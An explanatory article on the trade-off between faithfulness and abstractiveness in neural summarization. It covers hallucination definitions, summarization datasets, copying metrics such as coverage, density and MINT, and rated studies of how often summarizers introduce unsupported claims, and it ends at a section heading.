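# The trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness in automatic summarization

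## Extractive and abstractive summaries, and what faithfulness means

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its main information. Most current systems are neural networks that write the summary one word at a time, copying some words from the source (the document or documents being summarized) and supplying the rest themselves. Summaries that copy less have tended to contain more statements that the source does not support, which researchers call the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness.

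A short example comes from Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their source is a Washington Post article. It reports that the National Zoo's giant panda cub made his debut on a Wednesday, in five minutes of video that went out only as a live stream because of the pandemic, and that the closed zoo had not said when it would reopen. They generated three summaries of it:

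- The first begins with thirteen words lifted straight from the article and also lifts the remark that the zoo "has not said when it will reopen".
- The second is the same text with two changes: "his debut" becomes "its debut", and the last sentence now reads that it is not clear when the zoo will reopen. The article supports both versions.
- The third rewords much more, and goes wrong. It has the cub being born on Wednesday, in a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

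The three summaries score 46.1%, 67.2% and 79.5% on MINT, a measure from 0 to 100% that rises as a summary copies less. The second is only lightly reworded, but it scores 21 points above the first because each small change breaks up a long copied run. Only the third summary contains errors.

### From copying to rewording

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, give the usual definitions. Extractive methods assemble a summary exclusively from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive methods may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as a person writing an abstract would. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, define the terms more formally and classify some systems differently. For a source of M words and a summary of N words, an extractive system searches over all ways of filling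 the N places with words from the M source positions, in any order. If the chosen words must also keep their source order, the task is sentence compression. An abstractive system searches over every N-word sequence that its vocabulary allows. Rush and colleagues add in a footnote that the literature uses these terms inconsistently, and that some systems their developers call abstractive would be extractive by this definition.

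Most summaries fall between purely extractive and purely abstractive. Extractiveness is how much of a summary's wording comes from the source, and abstractiveness is its opposite. See and colleagues designed the pointer-generator network to work between the two. At each step, it calculates a probability p of generating a word from its vocabulary, leaving 1 − p for copying one from the source, and adds the two weighted distributions to choose the next word. BART, a later model, has no separate mechanism for copying. It is a general text-to-text network that learned from 160 gigabytes of text before it was trained to summarize. Dreyer and colleagues used BART for their experiments, as did Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) in *Faithful or Extractive?*.

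In that last training step, called fine-tuning, the developer takes many sources, each with a reference summary written by a person, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each word of the reference, given the source and the reference words before it. This minimizes the average of −log P(reference word), which has no term for whether the source supports the word. If a reference contains a name that the article never mentions, predicting that name lowers the average as much as predicting any other word.

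### What counts as faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything the summary says. Some papers, including that of Dreyer and colleagues, call this factuality or factual consistency. A hallucination is summary content that the source contradicts or does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported span, which can be a single word. They do not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document as hallucinations. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for large language models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3, which still hallucinate.

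Faithfulness is a relation between a summary and its source, so a summary can be true but unfaithful. One of the articles in the study by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but does not give the year of the election. One system added "2016", which is correct and also appears in the journalist's own summary, but is still a hallucination because the article does not contain it. Of the summaries from the best system in the study, which used the pretrained language model BERT, 26.9% were faithful and 73.1% contained a hallucination. Only 7.8% of all its summaries were unfaithful but true.

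Maynez and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on whether true additions should count as errors, but they consider such additions acceptable when they improve the summary. The strict definition, which counts them as errors, is at least easier to apply because a rater needs only the source. The raters for Maynez and colleagues had to consult Wikipedia and Google to check what was true. Under the strict definition, a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful, even though it is false.

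Fluency is also separate from faithfulness. For the same article, the pointer-generator network produced a readable sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", with the wrong party and the wrong first name. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes a generated sentence saying that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which the source gives as her date of birth. Some sentences are too garbled to judge for faithfulness. In the paper's pilot study, raters could not agree on whether a sentence saying that Chelsea had beaten Chelsea 5-3 was faithful.

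Finally, informativeness is how well a summary expresses the document's main points. Maynez and colleagues observe that a document always supports its own first sentence. A program that always returned that sentence would therefore be perfectly faithful, but its summaries would be of little use for many documents.

Hallucinations are either intrinsic or extrinsic. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) illustrates the difference with a source that mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the source (intrinsic), while one that adds a flood the source never mentions is unverifiable (extrinsic). In the original distinction, from Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, whether or not the document contradicts the result. For example, one system called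 Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", combining a name and an office that both occur in the article. They class this as intrinsic, although the article merely fails to confirm it. The newborn panda error is also intrinsic, since it combines "Wednesday" and "five minutes" from the article. Durmus and colleagues use "hallucination" only for information absent from the source, and call conflicting information "contradiction". Counts of "hallucinations" from different papers may therefore cover different kinds of error.

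### How raters and metrics judge it

Researchers check all other measures of faithfulness against human judgment, but studies that share the word "faithful" collect those judgments in quite different ways. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators, had three of them mark unsupported spans in each one-sentence summary, and counted a word as unsupported only when all three had marked it. Ladhak and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge each summary and took the percentage who chose "faithful".

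Dreyer and colleagues had their workers judge one randomly chosen sentence from each summary against the nine source sentences most similar to it. The workers saw the rest of the summary in gray, for context only. They were to answer "no" if the sentence contradicted the articles or added a fact the articles did not mention. Only about 15% of those who took the qualifying test passed. Professional news editors also judged seven sets of the summaries in full, and their faithfulness rates correlated with the workers' at 0.88, which is reassuring for such a short task.

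Durmus and colleagues dealt with the Chelsea problem by first asking annotators whether each sentence was meaningful. Only sentences that at least four of five annotators found meaningful were checked for faithfulness. For the unfaithful ones, annotators also said whether the information was absent from the source or conflicted with it. The researchers left out every sentence that exactly copied a source sentence or a continuous piece of one, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful, and this exclusion changes the resulting score a good deal.

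Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most comparisons also use automatic faithfulness metrics. The older standard score, ROUGE, measures word overlap with the reference summary and does not look at the source. The faithfulness metrics do, in several ways:

- Entailment metrics use a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, with the source as premise and the summary as conclusion.
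- FactCC is a BERT-based classifier that labels a summary sentence consistent or inconsistent. Its training examples include source sentences that its developers corrupted by rule.
- DAE applies the entailment idea to single grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and so can locate an error within a sentence.
- Question-answering metrics turn the summary into questions. FEQA, the metric of Durmus and colleagues, masks a name or noun phrase in the summary, generates a question to which it is the answer, and has a reading-comprehension model answer from the source. A mismatch suggests unfaithful content. QAGS is similar but answers each question from both texts and compares the answers.

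Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated with human faithfulness judgments at 0.43 and ROUGE scores at no more than 0.20, so neither metric could replace human raters.

More recently, researchers have used large language models to judge summaries. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven models to judge Arabic summaries, six of which also wrote summaries for the test. The older human labels remain useful for checking such judges. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, includes a test of whether a model can tell if the source supports a summary, with 1,250 items derived from the annotations of Maynez and colleagues.

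### The datasets

Five collections of sources and reference summaries, all in English, recur in research on the trade-off.

| Dataset | Source | Reference summary | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | One news article | Bullet-point highlights, 56 words on average | 312,000 pairs |
| XSum | One BBC article without its opening sentence | That opening sentence | 227,000 pairs |
| Multi-News | 2 to 10 news articles on one event | An editor's summary, about 260 words | 56,000 pairs |
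| Gigaword | First sentence of a news article | The headline | 4 million pairs |
| WikiHow | How-to instructions | Short summaries by the site's authors | 230,000 articles |

In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum because existing datasets favored extractive methods. They found that 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum's reference summaries were absent from the source, compared with about 54% for both CNN and DailyMail. The figure for Multi-News, which Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Multi-News*, is 57%, close to that of CNN/DailyMail.

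More than half of the word pairs in CNN/DailyMail's human summaries are new, so the label "near-extractive", which papers often give the dataset, fits those summaries rather badly. It better describes the systems trained on them. Durmus and colleagues found that a pointer-generator network trained on CNN/DailyMail produced only 3% new word pairs, and that about 70% of its sentences were source sentences or continuous pieces of them. The same architecture trained on XSum produced 74% new pairs, so how much a system copies depends heavily on its training data.

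Gigaword headlines reword their source sentences on a small scale. In an example from Rush and colleagues, a sentence in which the Russian defense minister calls for the creation of a joint front for combating global terrorism becomes "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". The standard preparation of the data, which *Faithful to the Original* (2017) describes, replaces every digit with a hash sign, so wrong dates and figures will mostly go unnoticed. *WikiHow* (Koupaee and Wang, 2018) introduced a dataset built from an online knowledge base instead of news. Ladhak and colleagues used single paragraphs from this dataset, each with a one-sentence summary. They chose Gigaword and WikiHow because they considered CNN/DailyMail too extractive for studying abstraction, and because most XSum reference summaries contain hallucinations.

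### Why the trade-off matters

Copying more of the source is the simplest way to make a summary more faithful. So when a method raises a system's faithfulness score, the system may be paraphrasing more accurately or only copying more, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The pointer-generator network on CNN/DailyMail shows roughly how much copied sentences can raise measured faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues excluded copied sentences and measured 70%, while Dreyer and colleagues included them and measured 92.5%. If the copied 70% of the network's sentences are all faithful, and 70% of the rest are, the overall figure should be about 91%. The two studies used different raters and procedures, so the close match may be partly luck, but copied sentences alone could account for nearly all of the difference.

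## How to measure how much a summary copies

To tell better paraphrasing from extra copying, researchers need a measure of copying. They have several, which can react quite differently to the same change in wording. A pair of sentences from Dreyer and colleagues shows how each one works:

- Source: the supreme court reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised questions
- Summary: the supreme court reserved its decision on a batch of pleas that have raised questions

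Both have 15 words. The summary replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that", leaving copied runs of five, five and three words.

### Novel n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and it is novel if it occurs nowhere in the source. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, count each distinct n-gram once:

novelty(n) = distinct novel n-grams in the summary ÷ distinct n-grams in the summary

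In the example, 2 of the 15 single words are novel (13%), as are 4 of the 14 pairs (29%), 6 of the 13 triples (46%) and 8 of the 12 four-word sequences (67%). The percentage rises with n because one new word makes every n-gram that contains it novel, so a novelty figure is hard to interpret without its n. For the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail, Kryściński and colleagues report that 14% of single words and 80% of four-word sequences are novel.

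See and colleagues warn that the count includes incorrectly copied words and fabrications alongside good paraphrases. Their baseline model, which had no copying mechanism, produced more novel n-grams than their final model, but many of them were errors. Kryściński and colleagues demonstrated the problem on purpose. They took a summarizer's output and inserted random words that the article did not contain. Novel single words rose from 2.5% to 3.1%, while the ROUGE score for single words fell only from 39.2 to 38.6. (They give the chance of an insertion as 0.0005 per word, which is too low for such a rise. The lowest rate in their plots, 0.005, fits better.)

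Counting novel n-grams is still common. *Not too long do read* (2025) applies this measure to very short summaries of scientific abstracts and finds that human writers use more new wording than any of the language models tested. The paper treats a higher value as a sign of creativity, but the count alone cannot show that a summary is creative.

### Coverage and density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, measure copied fragments instead. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the source. If it finds one, it records the run as a fragment and jumps to the word after it. Otherwise it marks the word as new and moves on by one. With |f| for the length of a fragment and |S| for the length of the summary, the two measures are:

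coverage = Σ|f| ÷ |S|

density = Σ|f|² ÷ |S|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. In the example it is (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 15 = 13/15, or 87%. Density is the average, over all the summary's words, of the length of the copied fragment each word lies in, with new words counting as 0. Each word in a five-word fragment counts as 5, so the fragment adds 25 to the total, and the density is (25 + 25 + 9) ÷ 15 = 59/15, or 3.9.

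Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the summary. Papers often misdescribe it as the average fragment length, as *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) does in a study of generated biomedical abstracts. In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary contains fragments of three and four words. The average fragment length is 3.5 words, but the density is (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

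The original paper's text counts a single matching word as a fragment, but the length test in its printed pseudocode would skip it. This difference doesn't affect the supreme court example, but it could change coverage considerably for a heavily reworded summary, whose only matches may be words such as "the" and "on".

The term "coverage" can also be confusing because papers use it differently. In *DomainSum* (2024), it means the share of the document's n-grams that appear in the summary, so a short summary would score low even if it were entirely copied. See and colleagues use it for a mechanism that prevents repetition. Ladhak and colleagues use Grusky and colleagues' definition to build control models that copy by known amounts.

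A summary that takes most of its words from the source but rearranges them has high coverage and low density. Reversing the order of the words in the supreme court source would leave coverage at 100% and reduce density from 15 to 1. Grusky and colleagues point out that rearranged source words can convey ideas the article does not contain.

Real summaries can reuse many source words without copying long passages. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024) presents a benchmark of English legal summarization in which more than 80% of the words in every dataset's summaries also occur in the source. The figures for word pairs are lower because the words come from scattered parts of the source. The BuzzFeed summaries in the *Newsroom* collection have consistently low density, but their coverage varies widely.

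### MINT

Dreyer and colleagues designed MINT to give one percentage that reflects both copied runs of words and copying interrupted by small edits. It starts from five measures of overlap. Four are n-gram precisions, p1 to p4, where pn is the share of the summary's n-grams that occur in the source. The fifth, lcsr, is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the summary. A common subsequence is a series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

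MINT = 1 − harmonic mean(p1, p2, p3, p4, lcsr)

In the example, the five values are 13/15, 10/14, 7/13, 4/12 and 13/15. Their harmonic mean is 0.58, so MINT is about 42%. Dreyer and colleagues give lcsr as 12/15, but a direct count gives 13/15, since all 13 copied words occur in the same order in both sentences. The difference changes MINT by less than one percentage point.

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lowest value than an ordinary average does, so the score depends heavily on the longer n-grams. With an ordinary average of the same five numbers, the example would score 34% instead of 42%. The harmonic mean breaks down when a summary shares no four-word sequence with its source, because one of the values is then zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore smooth the counts, averaging each with the counts for the next shorter and next longer n-grams. With smoothing, the example scores 41%.

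N-gram precision and the longest common subsequence each detect copying that the other misses. *Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization* (2018) points out that a score based only on the longest common subsequence ignores the rest of the summary. Suppose a 20-word summary copies two ten-word passages from the source but swaps their order. The longest common subsequence covers only half of the summary, the same as if the other ten words were new. N-gram precision is higher when both passages are copied, so it distinguishes the two cases. The longest common subsequence, in turn, detects long copied passages in which synonyms have replaced some of the words.

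The reference summaries of XSum have an average MINT of 87.8%, compared with 59.6% for those of CNN/DailyMail. Dreyer and colleagues left density out of MINT because it has no upper limit, which makes it harder than a percentage to combine with a faithfulness score. They report that density and MINT correlate highly, but the measures can rank systems differently. When BART trained on CNN/DailyMail was made to copy less, its summaries had a density of 2.2 and a MINT of 70.3%. BART trained on XSum, with its usual settings, had a density of 2.4 and a MINT of 80.2%. The CNN/DailyMail model was therefore slightly more abstractive by density but clearly less abstractive by MINT. Its copied runs were short, but more of its words followed the order of the source (an lcsr of 67%, against 55% for the XSum model).

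### Sentence categories

Durmus and colleagues classify whole summary sentences by how a writer could have assembled them from the source. The labels run from least to most abstractive, and each sentence gets the first one that fits:

1. Sentence extraction: it is identical to a source sentence.
2. Span extraction: it is a continuous piece of one source sentence.
3. Word extraction: it is what remains of one source sentence after deleting words. "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" comes from a longer sentence that also mentions Las Vegas and Instagram.
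4. Perfect fusion: it joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order.

The capybara sentence would be a perfect fusion if one source sentence named the animal and the next gave the number of followers. Coverage (100%) and density (3.3) would be the same whether or not it was a fusion, so the categories add information about where the pieces came from.

Systems also differ in how they copy. On CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator network copied 35% of its sentences whole. BERTSUM, a summarizer built on BERT, more often deleted words from a source sentence, which produced 53% of its output.

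The supreme court summary fits none of the four categories, because each requires every word to come from the source. About 98% of the pointer-generator network's sentences fall into one of the categories, but only 41% of those in the human summaries do. The other 59% could be anything from a copied sentence with one synonym swapped in to a complete rewrite, so Durmus and colleagues also report novel n-grams. They write that deleting words from a single source sentence accounts for almost half of the human sentences, but in their table word extraction accounts for only 9%, and all three single-sentence categories together for 13%.

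### Difficult cases

The table applies the measures to the supreme court source in every row except the fifth, which uses the sentence about the world's oldest person from Durmus and colleagues. MINT is smoothed only in the last two rows, where it would not work without smoothing.

| Summary | Faithful? | Coverage | Density | Novel 4-grams | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 100% | 15.0 | 0% | 0% |
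| Copy with "doubts" for "questions" | Yes | 93% | 13.1 | 8% | 7% |
| Copy with "decision" and "that" | Yes | 87% | 3.9 | 67% | 42% |
| Copy with "not" before "raised" | No | 94% | 10.8 | 23% | 15% |
| "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898" | No | 100% | 5.2 | 43% | 19% |
| "Judges have yet to rule on the petitions" | Yes | 38% | 0.4 | 100% | 95% |
| "Ministers have decided to resign on the spot" | No | 38% | 0.4 | 100% | 95% |

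Inserting "not" reverses what the source says about the pleas, yet the result scores closer to a copy on every measure than the faithful version with two synonyms. The scores depend only on how much of the wording is copied, and most of the words are still the source's.

Swapping synonyms has the opposite effect. Substituting "decision" and "that" doesn't condense or reinterpret anything, but it raises MINT from 0 to 42% and reduces density by almost three quarters. The position of a swap also matters. Changing only the last word has little effect on the scores, because it leaves a 14-word fragment intact. Changing only "verdict" to "decision" has the same effect on coverage, but it splits the sentence in two, which lowers density to 7.1 and raises MINT to 18%.

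The sentence about the oldest person joins the start of one source sentence to the birth date in the next, so all of its words are copied. It is a perfect fusion under the scheme of Durmus and colleagues, where "perfect" refers only to the joining.

The last two rows are designed to have identical scores. "Judges have yet to rule on the petitions" correctly follows from the court reserving its verdict, while the sentence about ministers has no basis in the source. Both share only "have", "on" and "the" with the source, so no measure of copying can distinguish them.

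### The effect of length

A longer source gives a summary more text to match by chance. When Dreyer and colleagues shortened the Multi-News sources from 800 words to 500, the average MINT of the unchanged human summaries rose from 72.8% to 78.2%, because some of the matching text had been cut. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) pairs short event summaries with clusters of news articles. As the clusters grow, coverage rises until nearly all of a summary's words occur somewhere in them. Long copied runs are still less common than in Multi-News, which the paper attributes to the short style of the summaries and the portal's guidelines for editors. Abstractiveness scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with very different source lengths.

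Summary length mainly affects density, which cannot exceed the number of words in the summary. A copied ten-word headline has a density of 10 and a copied 60-word passage has a density of 60, although both have 100% coverage.

A different weakness of counting novel n-grams is that a very short summary can score high. To prevent this when rewarding a model for novelty during training, Kryściński and colleagues multiplied the novelty score by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference summary. A ten-word summary with 50% novelty and a 40-word reference would then earn a reward of 12.5%. A summary twice as long as the reference would earn a reward of twice its novelty score.

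### A refinement from 2026

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, object that novel n-grams ignore the length of the source. A 20-word summary with half its words new gets the same score whether the source has 100 words or 10,000. They propose Summary Abstraction (SA), where S and O are the lengths of the summary and the source in words, and c is the share of the summary that overlaps with the source:

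SA = 2SO ÷ (S + O) × (1 − c)³

Reference Abstraction applies the same formula to the reference summary. The Abstraction Ratio (AR) drops the length term and divides the generated summary's (1 − c)³ by the reference's. An AR above 1 means that the generated summary has more new wording than the human-written reference. Overlap is calculated separately for single words, word pairs and the longest common subsequence.

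The length term does little to address their objection. For the 20-word summary, the term is 33 with a 100-word source and only 40 with a 10,000-word source. Doubling the summary's length has a much larger effect, almost doubling the score at the same overlap when the source is long. The cube pushes the scores of lightly edited copies close to zero. The supreme court summary has an SA of 0.04 on single words, out of a possible 15.

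Katwe and colleagues tested the scores on 50 XSum and 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, with summaries from four models. SA separated two models that mostly copy (BART and a compressed version of it, both trained on CNN/DailyMail) from the other two (PEGASUS, trained on XSum, and a small multilingual model). Plain overlap also separates them, since 97% of the words in both copying models' summaries came from the source, compared with 68% to 75% for the other two. Katwe and colleagues say they validated the cube by comparing it with alternatives, but they report no results for any other exponent.

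They also propose AR as a warning sign for hallucination. They label a value above 2 on word pairs "high risk", and 22 of the 50 PEGASUS summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles received that label. The study reports no human judgments of whether those summaries contained errors, so the threshold is untested. AR also varies with the type of overlap. The median for these PEGASUS summaries was 3.74 on single words and 0.85 on the longest common subsequence, which makes them much more abstractive than the human summaries by the first measure and slightly less abstractive by the second. The paper is also inconsistent. The abstract describes 100 XSum documents but the tables have 50, and one passage in the discussion interprets a high AR as too little abstraction, the reverse of the definition. For now, AR is better used to compare a summary's wording with a reference than to detect hallucinations.

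### What "more abstractive" means

Because the measures can disagree, a claim that one system is more abstractive than another depends on which of them the researchers used:

- With novel n-grams, more of its word sequences of a given length are absent from the source.
- With coverage, fewer of its words lie in copied fragments.
- With density, its words belong on average to shorter copied fragments, or to none.
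- With MINT, it has less overlap on a combination of short sequences and word order, in which the weakest overlap counts most.
- With the sentence categories, fewer of its sentences are whole or shortened copies of a single source sentence, and more are fusions of several.
- With AR, it has more new wording relative to a human summary of the same source.

All of these measure shared wording, not shared meaning. *SummVis* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as separate dimensions, which gives four categories: extraction shares both wording and meaning with the source, abstraction shares only the meaning, misinterpretation shares only the wording, and hallucination shares neither. A low overlap score could therefore indicate either abstraction or hallucination.

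Automatic measures of meaning are not reliable enough to show whether a summary is accurate. *SummVis* estimates similarity of meaning by comparing numerical representations of words. In one of its examples, the reference summary names a man the article does not name. One generated summary correctly used the word "man", which had a similarity of 0.21 to the name in the reference. Another invented the name "David", which scored 0.28.

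## Why more abstractive summaries have contained more errors

Overlap scores cannot distinguish a correct paraphrase from an invented claim, so measuring the trade-off also requires people to rate summaries for faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues collected such ratings in 2020 for five systems and two datasets, and concluded that the models of the time had an "inherent trade-off" between abstractiveness and faithfulness. Their results show a large difference between datasets, a much less regular one between systems, and only a faint one between sentences.

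### The 2020 ratings

Three of the five systems use the pointer-generator's copying mechanism: the pointer-generator itself, FastRL and BottomUp. FastRL selects source sentences and rewrites them with a pointer-generator. BottomUp first picks out source words that are likely to belong in a summary, and its pointer-generator can copy only those words. The other two systems, BERTSUM and TConv, have no such mechanism. BERTSUM has a BERT-based encoder that was trained to select sentences before the full model was trained to write summaries. TConv is a convolutional network designed for XSum.

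For each combination of system and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 sentences that were not direct copies. Crowd workers then compared 200 of the meaningful ones with the source, following instructions not to use general knowledge. The faithfulness score is the average percentage of workers who chose "faithful", so a score of 70% does not mean exactly 70% of the sentences were free of errors.

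| Dataset | System | Copied sentences | New three-word sequences | Faithful, rated sentences | Faithful, all output (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 70% | 7% | 70.05% | 91% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 49% | 21% | 68.27% | 84% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 26% | 22% | 64.17% | 73% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSUM | 14% | 23% | 95.03% | 96% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 0% | 91% | 40.33% | 40% |
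| XSum | TConv | 0% | 95% | 38.96% | 39% |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 0% | 91% | 60.54% | 61% |

"Copied sentences" includes continuous pieces of source sentences. The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's figures, not a result that Durmus and colleagues report. If c is the copied share of a system's sentences and f is the faithfulness of the rest, and every copied sentence is faithful, then:

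faithfulness of all output = c + (1 − c) × f

For BottomUp, this is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.64, or 73%. The calculation assumes that nonsensical sentences are as faithful as meaningful ones. Counting them as unfaithful instead would lower the four CNN/DailyMail estimates by 1 to 7 points without changing their order.

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail also made different kinds of errors from those trained on XSum. They more often contradicted the source, typically by wrongly combining parts of it. For example, one summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid as the players who could return for a football match, when the source sentence named Ross Wallace and Steven Reid. Models trained on XSum more often added information that was not in the source. One of them summarized an article about a body found on private land near Shrewsbury by stating that police had identified a murder after finding a body in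 a river in Cumbria.

### Four different correlations

The claim that more abstractive summaries contain more errors could be about different datasets, different systems, different settings of one system, or individual sentences. It could be true for any one of these without being true for the others.

The evidence is clearest in comparisons between datasets. The pointer-generator scored about 30 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and BERTSUM about 34 points lower. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for a much larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5, trained separately on XSum and on Reddit posts with short summaries. Coverage was 69% on XSum and 91% on Reddit, and an entailment classifier accepted 64% of the XSum summaries and 94% of the Reddit ones. The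 classifier is lenient, since human raters found only 27% of a sample of the XSum summaries fully supported. Such metrics may also favor copied wording. The datasets also differ in more than abstractiveness. XSum has one-sentence summaries and source articles without their opening sentence. Source length alone can change an abstractiveness score, as the shortened Multi-News articles showed.

Among systems trained on the same dataset, the more abstractive ones tend to be less faithful, with important exceptions. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected expert ratings of summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 systems. The ratings of consistency, their term for faithfulness, had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.65 with density, 0.35 with coverage and −0.57 with the share of new three-word sequences. A tau of 0.65 means that, ties aside, the system with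 the higher density was also the more consistent in about 82% of pairs. Some of this may come from systems that can only copy, since 4 of the 16 are extractive according to *HaRiM+* (2022), which uses the same ratings to test a metric.

A more capable model can copy less and still make fewer errors. BERTSUM is the main exception to the trade-off in the results of Durmus and colleagues. On CNN/DailyMail, it copied the fewest sentences and had the most new three-word sequences, but it was also the most faithful. On XSum, 97% to 99% of the three-word sequences in all three systems' rated sentences were new, while faithfulness ranged from 39% to 61%. When Roit and colleagues trained T5 on XSum, the 220-million-parameter version had slightly higher coverage than the 11-billion-parameter version (72% against 69%), but the classifier accepted fewer of its summaries (52% against 64%).

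Within one system, faithfulness and abstractiveness can move in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on which setting changes. Roit and colleagues trained their summarizer further with reinforcement learning, using the entailment classifier's score for each summary against its article as the reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved its ability to summarize. Reducing the penalty raised both the classifier's acceptance rate and coverage, which is consistent with the trade-off. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words less random, also raised coverage but reduced the acceptance rate.

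Among individual sentences, word overlap with the source correlates only weakly with faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues compared overlap with human faithfulness scores for 748 CNN/DailyMail sentences and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.16, which account for less than 3% of the variation. They found no significant correlation for 286 XSum sentences. The test was limited in two ways. The sample had no fully copied sentences, and the researchers averaged each sentence's overlap over every sentence in the source, so a sentence that closely follows one part of a long article would score low. Still, the evidence for their general claim that outputs with less overlap are more likely to be unfaithful comes mainly from the comparison between datasets.

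### Copying preserves the source's claims

The simplest explanation for the trade-off is that a sentence copied exactly from the source usually makes the same claim it made there, although it can mislead out of context. A system that copies more sentences therefore has fewer chances to introduce errors.

The difference in faithfulness between the pointer-generator and FastRL seems to come mostly from how often each system copied a whole sentence or a piece of one, rather than how heavily it reworded the rest. In the rated sentences, which exclude copies, 50% of FastRL's three-word sequences were new, against 13% of the pointer-generator's, but FastRL's faithfulness was less than 2 points lower. With copies included, the estimated gap is 7 points.

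BERTSUM copied the least, so copying cannot explain its lead. It did edit cautiously in one respect, since 53% of its sentences were single source sentences with words removed. But FastRL produced 40% of its sentences the same way, and these made up more than three quarters of the output it did not copy directly. Only 68% of that output was faithful, so deleting words does not by itself keep a sentence accurate.

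### Merging source sentences introduces errors

A summary often has to combine information from several sentences, and a system can connect the wrong pieces even when it copies all the words. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, studied this in five systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. To find summary sentences that combined two source sentences, they automatically matched each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence, removed the shared words, and looked for another source sentence that shared at least two content words with the remainder. An average of four crowd workers then judged each of 500 system sentences and 100 reference sentences.

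The workers rated 61.7% of the merged system sentences faithful, compared with 88.4% of the merged reference sentences. The rate depended on how the pieces came together:

- Joining two continuous pieces of similar length: 83%
- Joining a longer piece to a shorter one: 69%
- Replacing a pronoun or description with a description from the other sentence: 53%
- Any other method: 25%

These results show that complicated merges often failed, but not that merging is riskier than shortening a single sentence, because the workers did not rate any single-sentence summaries. Simple joins also keep more of the original wording, so the list may partly reflect copying. Agreement between the workers was relatively low, and the pointer-generator contributed only 37 sentences and FastRL only 16.

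Merging probably explains part of the gap between the pointer-generator and BottomUp. The pointer-generator merged 6% of its sentences, and 23% of those were unfaithful, compared with 16% and 43% for BottomUp. Unfaithful merged sentences therefore made up about 1.5% of the pointer-generator's output and 7% of BottomUp's, a difference of less than 6 points. In the ratings of Durmus and colleagues, the estimated gap between the two systems is 18 points. Merging would account for roughly a third of that gap, though the studies used different raters and procedures.

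Better models can merge sentences more accurately without copying more. Among summary sentences that were not directly copied on CNN/DailyMail, about 19% of BERTSUM's and 8% of FastRL's combined pieces of two source sentences, yet BERTSUM was much more faithful. Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020) compared systems more closely in *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization*. They gave each system two source sentences to merge and selected 200 cases in which every system had combined them. Five workers then judged whether each result was true to the two sentences and added no new meaning.

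| Writer | Three-word sequences found in the source | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 73% | 64% |
| Transformer that started from BERT | 54% | 72% |
| Human reference | 21% | 67% |

The Transformer copied less than the pointer-generator and its summaries were more accurate, but it still made serious mistakes. According to one pair of source sentences, the International Criminal Court had opened an examination that could lead to war crimes investigations against Israelis, and Israel and the United States had opposed the Palestinians' efforts to join the court. The Transformer wrote that Israel and the United States were investigating possible war crimes.

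### Raters agree less about abstractive text

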